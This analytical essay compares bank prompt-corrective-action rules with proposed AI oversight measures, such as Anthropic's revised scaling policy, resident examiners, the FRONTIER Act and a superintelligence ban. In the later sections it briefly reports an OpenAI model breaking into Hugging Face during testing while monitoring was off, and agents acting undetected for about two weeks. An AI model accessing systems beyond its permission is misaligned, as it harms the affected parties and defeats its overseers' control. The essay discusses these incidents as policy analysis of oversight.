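The best response therefore depends on how likely the shock seemed beforehand, which a capital ratio does not show. Kocherlakota and Shim suggest that Japan's reluctance to close weak banks in the 1990s may have been justified for this reason. *Optimal Forbearance of Bank Resolution*, which studies a regulator watching uninsured depositors withdraw, likewise finds that the fastest intervention isn't always best.

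But Kocherlakota and Shim leave out moral hazard, the main reason for binding the supervisor. An earlier paper by Shim includes it and finds that the regulator should always act promptly, but should sometimes, at random, rescue the bank instead of closing it. In the thrift crisis, falling interest rates saved many insolvent thrifts, but most of those that failed to attract new private capital did not survive.

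### Whether banks changed their behaviour

Banks became much stronger after Congress passed the law. Aggarwal and Jacques (1998), in *Assessing the Impact of Prompt Corrective Action on Bank Capital and Risk*, count 388 undercapitalized banks at the end of 1991, 142 a year later and 48 at the end of 1993. Most of the decline came before the restrictions took effect in December 1992, as one would expect if banks were hurrying to avoid them. Large banking groups also sold nearly $20 billion of new shares from 1991 to 1993, a third more than in the previous 15 years combined.

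But some undercapitalized banks disappeared because regulators closed them. The economy was also recovering, and interest rates were falling. In September 1992 the FDIC had predicted that the new rules would affect 325 institutions with $230 billion of assets. A year later fewer than 1 percent of banks were undercapitalized, and American Banker's *Upturn Made Plans for Early Intervention Irrelevant* credited the economic upturn.

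Aggarwal and Jacques tried to separate the two explanations by studying 2,552 banks with at least $100 million of assets. They used 1991 as a control year, since the law passed only that December, and compared weaker banks with well-capitalized ones in each year. They also controlled for size, income and ownership. Because a bank required to hold more capital might make riskier loans in response, they estimated the changes in capital and risk together.

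Estimates suggest that weaker banks responded to the law. For an adequately capitalized bank with a leverage ratio of 4.5 percent, being in that category was associated with an extra rise in the ratio of about 0.3 percentage points in 1991, 0.8 in 1992 and 0.9 in 1993. Undercapitalized banks also responded more strongly in 1992 than in 1991, although they had already been raising capital quickly before the law.

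The banks do not seem to have offset this by taking more risk. Compared with well-capitalized banks, undercapitalized ones increased their risk-weighted assets by 3.7 percent of total assets in 1991, then reduced them by 1.6 percent in 1992 and 3.7 percent in 1993. When the economists measured risk by unpaid loans instead, they mostly found no clear effect.

The study acknowledges that it cannot isolate the effect of prompt corrective action. New international rules on risk-based capital, which finished phasing in at the end of 1992, also rewarded banks for this shift towards safer assets. Other parts of the 1991 law took effect in the same period. Comparing weak banks with strong ones controls for changes that affected both equally, but weak banks may have had more to gain from the recovery.

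Supervisors' orders probably explain little of the change. The General Accounting Office reviewed 61 banks that had been undercapitalized at some time in 1993 or 1994 and found that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had issued prompt corrective action directives to only eight of them by the end of 1995. If the law did change behaviour, the threat of restrictions seems to have mattered more than their use. The FDIC's average loss rate on failed banks did not fall at first. It was nearly 14 percent both just before and just after the law.

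### What delay costs

Estimates of the cost of delay vary greatly with the alternative rule that researchers assume. Cole and White (2017), in *When time is not on our side*, studied 433 commercial banks that the FDIC closed between 2007 and 2014. They estimate that delay could have cost as much as $18.5 billion, or 37 percent of the FDIC's $49.8 billion cost from the closures.

Prompt corrective action was already in force during those years, so the figure measures what a stricter rule might have saved. Cole and White want banks to write down bad loans earlier, which would make capital ratios fall sooner. Their estimate therefore doesn't separate the benefit of mandatory closure from the benefit of earlier write-downs. It also covers only banks that closed, so it leaves out the cost of closing any that would have recovered.

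By contrast, a contribution to the symposium volume *History of the Eighties* argues that the 1991 law's closure rule would have saved the FDIC little in the previous wave of failures, in the 1980s, and that supervisors had usually restricted troubled banks before the law would have required them to. The two findings are compatible if the legal trigger comes too late to save much, which was Benston and Kaufman's complaint. *Fixing prompt corrective action* even reports a higher average loss rate in the financial crisis than before the law.

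Delay may also harm the wider economy. *Does Going Easy on Distressed Banks Help the Macroeconomy?* compares US states that had more and less forbearance during the thrift crisis. States with more forbearance had more lending and property activity at first, then larger falls in credit and output growth after forbearance ended in 1989. States with weak economies might have been more lenient anyway, so the author predicts forbearance from the spread of a particular bank charter in the 1800s. This works only if the charter had no other lasting effect on the states' economies. The paper suggests that stricter policy could have avoided the 1990–91 recession. That seems a lot to infer from differences between states, since some lending may only have moved between them.

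### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework, once contained something close to a mandatory restriction. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

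Anthropic's main reason for narrowing its safety pledge was competition. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic also said it had hoped for an industry consensus on risks that had not formed. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member preferred more flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The new policy relies on a safety roadmap, published risk reports and outside review.

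Advocates of binding rules take this as proof that a company's own triggers do not bind it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi wrote that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments, though he thought it better to say so openly than to break them quietly later. A commenter in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong discussion, called the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive" and said the old text had clearly been presented as unconditional. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions between April and July. The equivalent in the closure game would be letting the bank decide whether the supervisor must close it.

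The reversal shows how easily a developer can remove its own trigger, though one case does not prove that every voluntary commitment will fail. Anthropic's reasons also differ from those of a supervisor who wants to avoid blame. It objects to stopping alone, and a law that restricted all developers on the same terms would largely meet that objection, at least within one country. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without regulation. Legislators would still have to decide where to put the triggers, despite the same lack of agreement about the risks.

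## The case for leaving the step to supervisors' judgement

If nobody can agree where to set the triggers, one option is to make them non-binding. On this view, no single number captures how much danger a bank is in. Two banks with the same capital ratio may differ in how quickly their depositors could leave, how far their loans depend on one industry, and whether their managers are competent. An examiner can weigh these differences and choose a remedy that suits the bank. For example, replacing a reckless chief executive would probably help a bank more than banning it from opening branches.

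Supporters of this approach want supervisors to have strong powers and to decide for themselves when to use them. The European Union has supervised its banks in roughly this way since 2015.

### Europe's early intervention powers

The Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive of 2014 governs how EU countries deal with weak and failing banks. Articles 27 to 29 let supervisors step in before a bank fails. The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area, and national authorities supervise most others.

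| Article | When the supervisor may act | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | The bank has breached its requirements, or is likely to in the near future | Make the bank carry out its recovery plan, change its strategy or structure, call a shareholders' meeting, or replace unfit managers |
| 28 | Its finances have deteriorated significantly, or it has seriously broken the rules, and Article 27 measures are not enough | Remove some or all of the senior management or board |
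| 29 | Replacing the management is not enough | Appoint a temporary administrator, normally for up to a year |

A supervisor can use Article 27 while the bank still meets every requirement, if a breach looks likely. The directive names some warning signs, including worsening liquidity, rising leverage, bad loans and concentrated lending. It also suggests one numerical trigger, the bank's capital requirement plus 1.5 percentage points, so a bank that must hold 10 percent would reach it at 11.5 percent. But supervisors don't have to adopt this trigger, and a bank that reaches it faces no automatic restriction under these articles.

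A temporary administrator can replace the board or work alongside it, and the supervisor decides which of the board's powers the administrator receives. The three articles therefore form a loose sequence of escalating measures, and each step depends on a supervisor's judgement.

The European Banking Authority, which writes common standards for EU supervisors, issued guidelines on the triggers for early intervention in 2015. They rely mainly on supervisors' annual review of each bank, which produces scores from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). A supervisor should consider early intervention if a bank's overall score is 4, or if it is 3 and the bank scores 4 on its business model, governance, capital or liquidity. Sharp changes in important indicators can also prompt a decision on whether to intervene, as can events such as a large fraud, a serious IT failure or a sudden outflow of deposits.

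These triggers require the supervisor to investigate and decide whether to intervene, but it may decide not to. The guidelines also leave supervisors to set their own thresholds for most indicators. A governance score of 4 is itself a judgement, so a supervisor who would rather not intervene can avoid having to decide by giving a 3.

### Why supervisors rarely used these powers

The European Banking Authority reported in 2021 that supervisors had seldom used early intervention measures. One reason was that they already had similar powers under ordinary banking law, often under conditions that were easier to meet. They could require more capital, limit a bank's business or demand a plan without first showing that a breach was likely.

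Publicity was another obstacle. A bank with traded shares or bonds may have to tell investors about a formal intervention, and the news could cause the withdrawals that the supervisor hoped to prevent. The ECB also faced a legal difficulty. The powers came from a directive, which each country writes into its own law, so it had to apply different national versions of them.

Low use doesn't prove that supervisors did nothing, since they may have achieved the same results with their ordinary powers. But in 2018 the European Court of Auditors criticised the ECB's guidance for lacking objective criteria for deciding that a bank had entered a crisis. In 2021 it again pointed to the lack of objective, quantified thresholds for early intervention. The auditors were asking Europe to move some way towards the American model.

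Banca Carige, a bank in Genoa, shows how useful the powers can be. In December 2018 its largest shareholder declined to support a €400 million capital increase, and most of the board then resigned. The ECB appointed three temporary administrators on 2 January 2019. They kept the bank open while they looked for investors, and it raised €700 million, much of it from a fund financed by other Italian banks. The administrators left after about a year. The ECB acted late, though, stepping in only after Carige had struggled for years and its board had collapsed.

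The EU's General Court also annulled the appointment in 2022, ruling that the ECB had relied on a ground, significant deterioration, that was missing from the Italian provision it cited. The ECB appealed. A supervisor who expects years of litigation has another reason to prefer informal pressure.

Banco Popular in Spain failed much faster. It had large losses on property loans and had replaced its chairman in February 2017, but it still reported capital above its minimum that spring. Depositors withdrew growing amounts of money. On 6 June the ECB declared that the bank was failing or likely to fail, and the authorities sold it overnight to Banco Santander for one euro. The ECB never appointed a temporary administrator. By the time of the run, an administrator could have done little because Popular needed cash within days.

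A capital trigger would also have missed Popular's final crisis. The case for judgement is that a supervisor could have acted on the property loans much earlier, when the bank had time to sell assets or raise money. Europe's rules allowed supervisors to act that early but didn't require it.

The European Commission proposed changes in April 2023 as part of a wider reform of bank crisis management. It wanted to remove the overlap between early intervention powers and ordinary supervisory powers, and to put the ECB's early intervention powers in a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. Supervisors would no longer have to work through Articles 27, 28 and 29 in order, and could appoint an administrator on the same conditions as any other early intervention measure. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement on the wider reform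 in June 2025.

These changes would deal with the legal obstacles but do less about a supervisor's reluctance to act, because the supervisor would still decide whether to intervene.

### Why US regulators resisted more triggers

US bank regulators have made a similar case for judgement. In 1991 Congress told them, in section 39, to set numerical standards for matters other than capital, including a maximum ratio of troubled assets to capital and a minimum level of earnings. These standards would have been the basis for noncapital triggers.

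Congress dropped the requirement for numerical standards in 1994, before they took effect, and the agencies issued general guidelines the next year. The agencies wanted standards that would identify emerging problems without dictating how banks should be run. A fixed limit on troubled assets, for instance, would be the same for a bank with ample reserves as for one with none. A sound bank could also exceed the limit because of a temporary slump in its region.

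In 2011 GAO recommended that the agencies consider noncapital triggers, and they still did not add any. They had some reason to object, because a mandatory trigger could force supervisors to restrict a healthy bank, which would harm its customers and might damage confidence in it. But the agencies were also protecting their own discretion, as they had when they opposed Benston and Kaufman's plan. Discretion protects a bank's customers only if supervisors use it, and at Silicon Valley Bank the Federal Reserve escalated slowly despite knowing of serious weaknesses.

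US bank supervisors can keep other measures discretionary because the capital triggers serve as a backstop. An AI regulator has no equivalent of a capital ratio, so if it relied on judgement, it might have no backstop.

### Resident examiners for AI developers

The most detailed AI proposal of this type is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law that the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published in August 2026. It would cover developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Only the largest training runs reach that level today.

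Each developer would publish a safety framework covering five areas of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats;
- offensive cyber capability;
- automated AI research;
- harmful manipulation;
- autonomy, including loss of human control.

For each risk, the framework would have to set out how the developer tests for it, which results require a response, when the developer must notify the government, and under what conditions development or deployment must stop. The regulator would set minimum standards for all frameworks and update them regularly, and no update could reduce the public's margin of safety. A developer could therefore no longer weaken its commitments below the federal minimum.

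The blueprint separates whether a developer follows its own framework from whether that framework is good enough, two questions that voluntary frameworks tend to blur. Accredited private firms might eventually help to answer the first, but the government would always answer the second itself.

To check this, the group wants a dedicated oversight team modelled on the Federal Reserve's standing supervision of the largest banks, while other federal staff test the models. The group argues that each would catch what the other misses. Tests can show that a model crossed a threshold and its developer did nothing, while examiners can discover that the developer never ran a test.

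Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario* illustrates the process with an invented company, Unicorn AI. A team of 10 to 12 federal examiners works at Unicorn permanently. They can read its test results and its records of who raised concerns with whom, but they don't approve its research or product decisions. The author, Morgan Plummer, argues that such a team would notice when an evaluation that used to take six weeks suddenly takes two, and would know to ask why.

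Unicorn must give 45 days' notice before its own staff start using a new model. A separate federal team then has 30 days to test the model in a government-controlled environment, without the safeguards Unicorn plans to add. The team gets further on cyberattack tasks than Unicorn's own testers did, far enough to cross a threshold in Unicorn's framework. Unicorn believes its existing safeguards are sufficient, and the federal team disagrees.

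The lead examiner sends a findings letter, and Unicorn has seven days to respond. It submits a plan to improve its testing method, repeat its evaluation and add safeguards. Meanwhile, Unicorn stops using the model internally, as its own framework requires once the threshold is crossed. The parties settle the matter in a few weeks without publicity. The regulator later makes the better testing method a minimum standard for every developer.

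If the federal team began on the day of notice and took its full 30 days, the letter went out immediately, and the reply took seven days, eight days would remain before the planned start of internal use. The timetable is tight but seems workable for one disputed threshold. It would be harder to keep if several developers finished new models in the same month.

### Where the judgement lies

European supervisors use judgement to decide both whether a bank is in trouble and what to do about it. Under the blueprint, examiners judge whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are adequate, but the developer's framework fixes much of the response in advance, including the order to stop. The blueprint therefore mixes rules and discretion, although it lacks a common set of rungs for the whole industry.

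The most important feature of the proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation may be its rule for disagreements. If the developer and the government dispute whether a safeguard is adequate, the developer would have to halt further development or deployment until they resolve the matter. Delay usually favours a weak bank, but here it would hurt the developer, giving it a reason to cooperate. The rule would also give examiners a lot of leverage to demand more than the standards require. The 30-day limit on testing partly offsets this, since the developer may proceed if the testing team finds nothing in time, and the team must justify any extension in writing.

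Confidentiality would help with the publicity problem that European supervisors faced. A developer has no depositors who might run, but news of a failed test could affect its customers and investors, and examiners might hesitate to cause that. But outsiders could not tell a supervisor who solved a problem quietly from one who ignored it. Permanent examiners may also grow close to the company. The group would rotate them and restrict moves between the government and the developers, though with rotation examiners would lose some of the familiarity that makes them useful.

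The blueprint also depends heavily on thresholds that developers draft. A vague stopping condition would leave examiners with little to enforce, so the federal minimum would have to specify when development stops. In the Unicorn story, the examiners find the problem in time and the company gives in within weeks, but this shows only how the system should work.

The Hugging Face breach suggests a gap in the scenario, in which federal testing takes place shortly before a developer's staff start using a model. A developer's own tests could go wrong before the federal team arrives, as OpenAI's did in that breach. Resident examiners might have asked why monitoring was off, but only if they had known the test was taking place.

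Under the blueprint, examiners would interpret the pace of automated research. Developers would file quarterly figures on measures such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of that work's output that people check. They would report any major change within four business days. In the Unicorn story, an automated system takes over much of the company's evaluation work and human review falls sharply. The lead examiner verifies the figures and considers whether to recommend new standards or other action. Under a scheme like section 38, a large enough fall in human review would have triggered a restriction automatically.

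Senior officials could order an immediate halt or recall a model in response to a danger that was not foreseen when the standards were written. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The group wants legal criteria for every use of discretion, partly because, it claims, the Trump administration regularly blocks model releases on unspecified criteria. It also wants the whole law to expire after nine years unless Congress renews it.

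### Proposals in Congress

Two proposals from House members in November 2026 would also let officials choose how to respond. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a summary of her revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November. She promised in her office's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, that the full text would follow. It had not appeared a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

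The revisions would let officials order a developer to make specific corrections. This resembles Article 27 more than a shutdown power, because officials could address a faulty test or a weak safeguard without stopping the company. According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the original bill already included emergency orders against imminent catastrophic risk. Corrective orders would give officials a milder option to use first. How much these orders helped would depend on the final wording, especially on what officials had to prove and whether they ever had a duty to act.

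*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Trahan may have to proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes.

On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks on developers' work. Jacobs said the bill would include civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Like Trahan's revision, the bill would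 let states adopt stronger rules.

The gap between penalties and emergency stops is wide. A fine may mean little to a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, and officials may hesitate to stop a model until the danger is obvious. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text, so they have time to add intermediate measures.

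## The case for one decisive stop instead of gradual steps

Some lawmakers think intermediate measures are the wrong approach. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would permanently ban AI that exceeds human abilities in most areas or could destroy or disempower humanity, and would pause work on the most advanced models in the meantime. Sanders argues that a driver heading for a cliff should brake hard, not just slow down (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

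A weak bank usually loses its capital gradually, as loans go bad, so restricting its growth directly limits how much more it can lose. A mild restriction on an AI developer may do far less. Suppose tests show that a model can help design a biological weapon. Banning bonuses at the company, or stopping it from signing new customers, would leave the model just as useful to a terrorist who already had access. Only withdrawing the model or adding effective safeguards would reduce the danger.

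Gradual steps also give a company more to negotiate over. An undercapitalized bank and its supervisor can spend up to 105 days settling a capital plan, even though the capital ratio itself leaves little to dispute. An AI developer could dispute the test result as well as the remedy. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, makes a related complaint about promises that companies interpret for themselves. It notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each pledged to stop or pause if their models outran their safeguards, and claims that none has taken meaningful steps to honour this. That is a little unfair to OpenAI, which paused some work on Astra in August, although OpenAI itself chose what to pause.

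The last step might also come too late. A supervisor has 90 days to close a critically undercapitalized bank, whereas a model can attack another company's computers within hours. By the sponsors' count, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done in July. This argument depends on the assumption that AI failures are sudden, but if they are, gradual steps with long deadlines would be little help.

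### Pausing until the rules exist

The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would start immediately and cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the bill's threshold every year. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the pause would bar developers from training, modifying or fine-tuning these systems, and from deploying any they had not yet released. Read literally, this would stop a developer from retraining a released model to fix a safety flaw.

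The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had set safety rules. Developers would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that they would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release. Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

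If a computing-power threshold triggered the pause, nobody would have to prove that a particular model was dangerous. Before training begins, a developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use, so the trigger cannot come late. However, a harmless model might exceed the threshold, and a dangerous but efficient one might stay below it.

The permanent ban would be harder to apply in time, because regulators could confirm that a system exceeds human abilities in most areas only after someone had built it. The department's duties would include supervising the destruction of any superintelligence. The bill therefore also bans systems with certain "precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive people, help design weapons of mass destruction or modify their own functions. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists unauthorized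 access to secured systems among the bill's criteria. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face seems to meet that criterion, so the ban might apply to some existing models.

Even an outright ban needs a threshold, and the one in Sanders and Casar's superintelligence bill has changed. Their early summary, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Three weeks later, their announcement of the bill covered only systems that exceed human performance across most domains, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

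When the pause ends also depends on politics. An administration could prolong it by leaving posts in the department empty, or end it sooner by filling them quickly and writing weak rules.

Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won majorities in the next Congress, but Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make any AI law uncertain. Opponents worry that a pause in the United States alone would help China. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, shares the sponsors' concern about superintelligence but prefers "a more measured approach".

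### Review before release

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a narrower bill on 10 November. Their American AI Security Act would stop each new model for a limited time while the National Security Agency (NSA) examined it. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that developers would have to give the agency access to a covered model and information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would repeat the process before deploying a substantially modified model.

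The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead without doing so if the government missed its deadline. A staff shortage at the NSA would therefore speed up releases, while one at Sanders's new department would prolong the pause.

The deadline protects developers from indefinite delay, but it also gives them a reason to submit models when the agency is busy. Congress could reduce that problem by letting the agency extend a review when it finds something specific to investigate.

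A review before release may also come too late for some dangers. OpenAI was still testing the unreleased model in the Hugging Face breach, and the bill would probably not have required anyone outside the company to look at it by then.

### Emergency orders

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Jay Obernolte introduced with Lori Trahan, instead lets developers carry on until an official orders them to stop. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with certain weapons, carrying out serious crimes or cyberattacks without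 meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

The Secretary could act quickly by issuing a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent. The provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days. To continue the stop, the Secretary would have to make a full written finding and issue a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed only with a new finding.

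A developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. If both take all the time allowed, the Secretary has only five days left to issue the final order before the provisional one lapses. If it lapses first, the Secretary cannot issue another provisional order unless the facts have materially changed.

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, a phrase the bill does not define. A court could overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The government's legal burden is therefore fairly low. The Secretary must lift an order once the developer meets its stated conditions or the imminent risk has passed.

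Anthropic's draft bill, which became public in October 2026, would make a stop harder to obtain. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the damage and casualty levels are the same as in the FRONTIER Act. The draft covers fewer dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

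The main difference is whether the model stays on during a dispute. Under the FRONTIER Act, it can be off while the developer challenges the order, whereas under Anthropic's draft it would apparently stay on until the department had persuaded the judge. An independent judge might prevent a politically motivated shutdown, but a few days' delay could matter a great deal if the danger is imminent.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | What officials must show | How the stop ends |
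|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (pause only) | Training with at least 10²⁵ operations | Congress, by passing the law | Nothing about the particular model | The new department is fully staffed and has set rules |
| American AI Security Act | A new or substantially modified covered model | NSA | Nothing before the review starts | The developer carries out the NSA's recommendations, or the government misses its deadline |
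| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Adequate evidence, if the developer requests a hearing | The order lapses, or the Secretary lifts it |
| Anthropic's draft | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Standard of proof not reported | Not reported |

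### Why an emergency order may also come late

When it is unclear whether a model is dangerous, a pause or a review keeps it off the market, at least for a while. An emergency power leaves it in use, because an official who suspects danger but cannot yet show it has no grounds for an order. Supporters of a single stop criticise gradual steps for reacting too late, but a stop that requires proof of imminent danger could have the same problem.

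Much depends on which evidence counts. Test results can arrive early, sometimes before the developer's own staff use a model. But they only show what the model can do under test conditions, so the developer can reply that its safeguards will prevent this in practice or that nobody is trying to misuse the model. An actual attack would be much more persuasive, but people may already have been hurt by then.

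The incidents of 2026 fall between the two. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* notes that none caused catastrophic casualties or billions of dollars in damage. After the Hugging Face breach, an official who wanted to suspend the model would have had to argue that the next break-in could be hundreds of times worse, which may well be true but is hard to prove.

The FRONTIER Act may allow earlier action than its emergency language suggests. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, so arguably the risk must be present, not the harm. A model that could help someone build a weapon next year might then qualify today. The bill also sets no minimum probability. A 2 percent chance of 10,000 deaths means 200 deaths on average, and the Secretary could reasonably call that material. Developers would surely argue for a narrower reading,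 and a cautious Secretary might accept it.

The bill also tries to get warnings to the Secretary early. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire licensed private verifiers to check whether their safeguards are adequate. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. Smaller developers could still face an emergency order, but the Secretary would be less likely to hear about a risk at one of these companies in time.

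Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act has an even later trigger. As Crowell & Moring describes it, the bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when AI systems cause certain catastrophic incidents. A shutdown might limit the damage from a continuing attack, but it would do little about one that had already ended.

### Whether officials would use a drastic power

Officials who have the power to stop a model may not use it. Stopping a popular one would disrupt its customers, cost the developer a lot of money and probably lead to a lawsuit. If no disaster followed, nobody could be sure the order had prevented one. An official who waited would face none of this unless something went wrong. Benston and Kaufman defended gradual sanctions for banks for much the same reason. A developer that expects officials to hesitate also has less reason to be careful.

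In June 2026, however, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic halted access to two models on 12 June because of export controls and restored it on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the controls. So officials will sometimes use a drastic power, even one that Congress wrote for other purposes. But the administration had already banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, and it might be slower to act against a company it was on good terms with.

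The FRONTIER Act does little to prevent hesitation. The verifier must refer an imminent danger, but the Secretary only "may" issue an order and does not have to explain a decision to do nothing. Section 38, by contrast, makes bank supervisors justify some omissions in writing. The bill would also bar anyone else in the federal government, including the president, from using other means to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This protects developers from improvised shutdowns, but it leaves no federal alternative if the Secretary is too cautious to act.

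Graduated restrictions can end in a stop, as those in section 38 do when the supervisor must appoint a receiver. Regulators also don't have to try every mild measure first. A single large loss can move a bank down several capital categories at once, and a sufficiently alarming test result could move an AI developer past several levels of restriction in the same way.

The FRONTIER Act already contains some parts of a graduated system. An emergency order can cover only certain users or purposes, or apply only while a particular safeguard is missing. For example, the Secretary could block anonymous customers from using a model for cybersecurity work and leave all other uses running. The verifiers can recommend corrections before an emergency order is needed, and Trahan's later revisions would let officials order those corrections. But under the bill as introduced, even the mildest emergency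 order requires the same finding of imminent catastrophic risk as a complete shutdown. Letting the Secretary impose narrow restrictions on weaker evidence would make early action easier while keeping the power to stop a model outright.

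## How late intervention came in US bank failures

Under section 38, a supervisor can restrict a bank once its capital ratio falls low enough, without having to show that the bank is about to fail. But the restrictions have usually come when the bank was already close to failing. Researchers warned of this within a few years of the law's passage.

David Jones and Kathleen Kuester King applied the law's capital thresholds to banks from 1984 to 1989, before the law existed. According to the summary of their 1995 paper in GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), they found that most banks at significant risk of failure in those years would not have counted as undercapitalized. In 1996 Joe Peek and Eric Rosengren, who studied banks in New England, concluded that capital would probably trigger intervention only after examiners already knew of a bank's problems. A trigger that late could still be useful,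 since Congress wanted to make supervisors act on what they knew. Jones and King's result is more worrying, because the thresholds can't force supervisors to act if most weak banks never reach them.

For more than a decade there were too few failures to test these predictions. Annual bank failures fell from 180 in 1992 to 4 in 2004, and no banks failed between June 2004 and January 2007.

### The banks that became undercapitalized

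More than 300 banks failed between 2007 and the end of 2010, at an estimated cost to the insurance fund of almost $60 billion. The fund had $50.7 billion at the start of 2007 and a deficit of $20.8 billion by the end of 2009.

GAO traced all 569 banks that fell into one of the three lowest capital categories between January 2006 and September 2010. The problem list in the table is the FDIC's list of banks with an overall CAMELS rating of 4 or 5.

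| Position in September 2010 | Banks |
|---|---|
| Failed | 270 |
| Still undercapitalized or on the problem list | 223 |
| Merged or dissolved, at little or no cost to the fund | 46 |
| Open, adequately capitalized and off the problem list | 30 |

Nearly half of the banks, 270 in all, had failed. Only about 5 percent had clearly recovered, and the outcome for another 223 was still undecided. Every failure cost the deposit insurance fund money, although the closure rule was supposed to make such losses rare. The median loss was 27.7 percent of the bank's assets, and the largest was 87 percent.

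Another 25 banks failed without ever being undercapitalized in their reports. Their median loss was 29.1 percent. After adjusting for differences in the banks' finances, GAO estimated that losses were 1 to 3 percentage points lower at banks that had gone through prompt corrective action, a gap that could be due to chance. This comparison is weak evidence about the law as a whole, because all 295 failed banks had operated under it. At most, it suggests that the restrictions achieved little once they applied.

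The restrictions under prompt corrective action often didn't apply for long before a bank failed. Nearly half of the 270 banks failed after two quarters or less in the lower capital categories. And 108 of them skipped the first of those categories, undercapitalized. 69 entered as significantly undercapitalized and 39 as critically undercapitalized, so those 39 faced the deadline for closure from the start. The regulators told GAO that prompt corrective action was not designed for such a steep downturn.

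### Losses before and after the law

*Did the Financial Reforms of the Early 1990s Fail?* (Balla, Prescott and Walter, 2015) compares commercial bank failures in the last crisis before the Prompt Corrective Action law with those in the first crisis after it.

| | 1986–92 | 2007–13 |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial banks that failed | 998 | 403 |
| FDIC losses as a share of failed banks' assets, net of remaining capital | 14% | 24% |
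| Average capital ratio in the quarter before failure | about −1.5% | about 1.5% |

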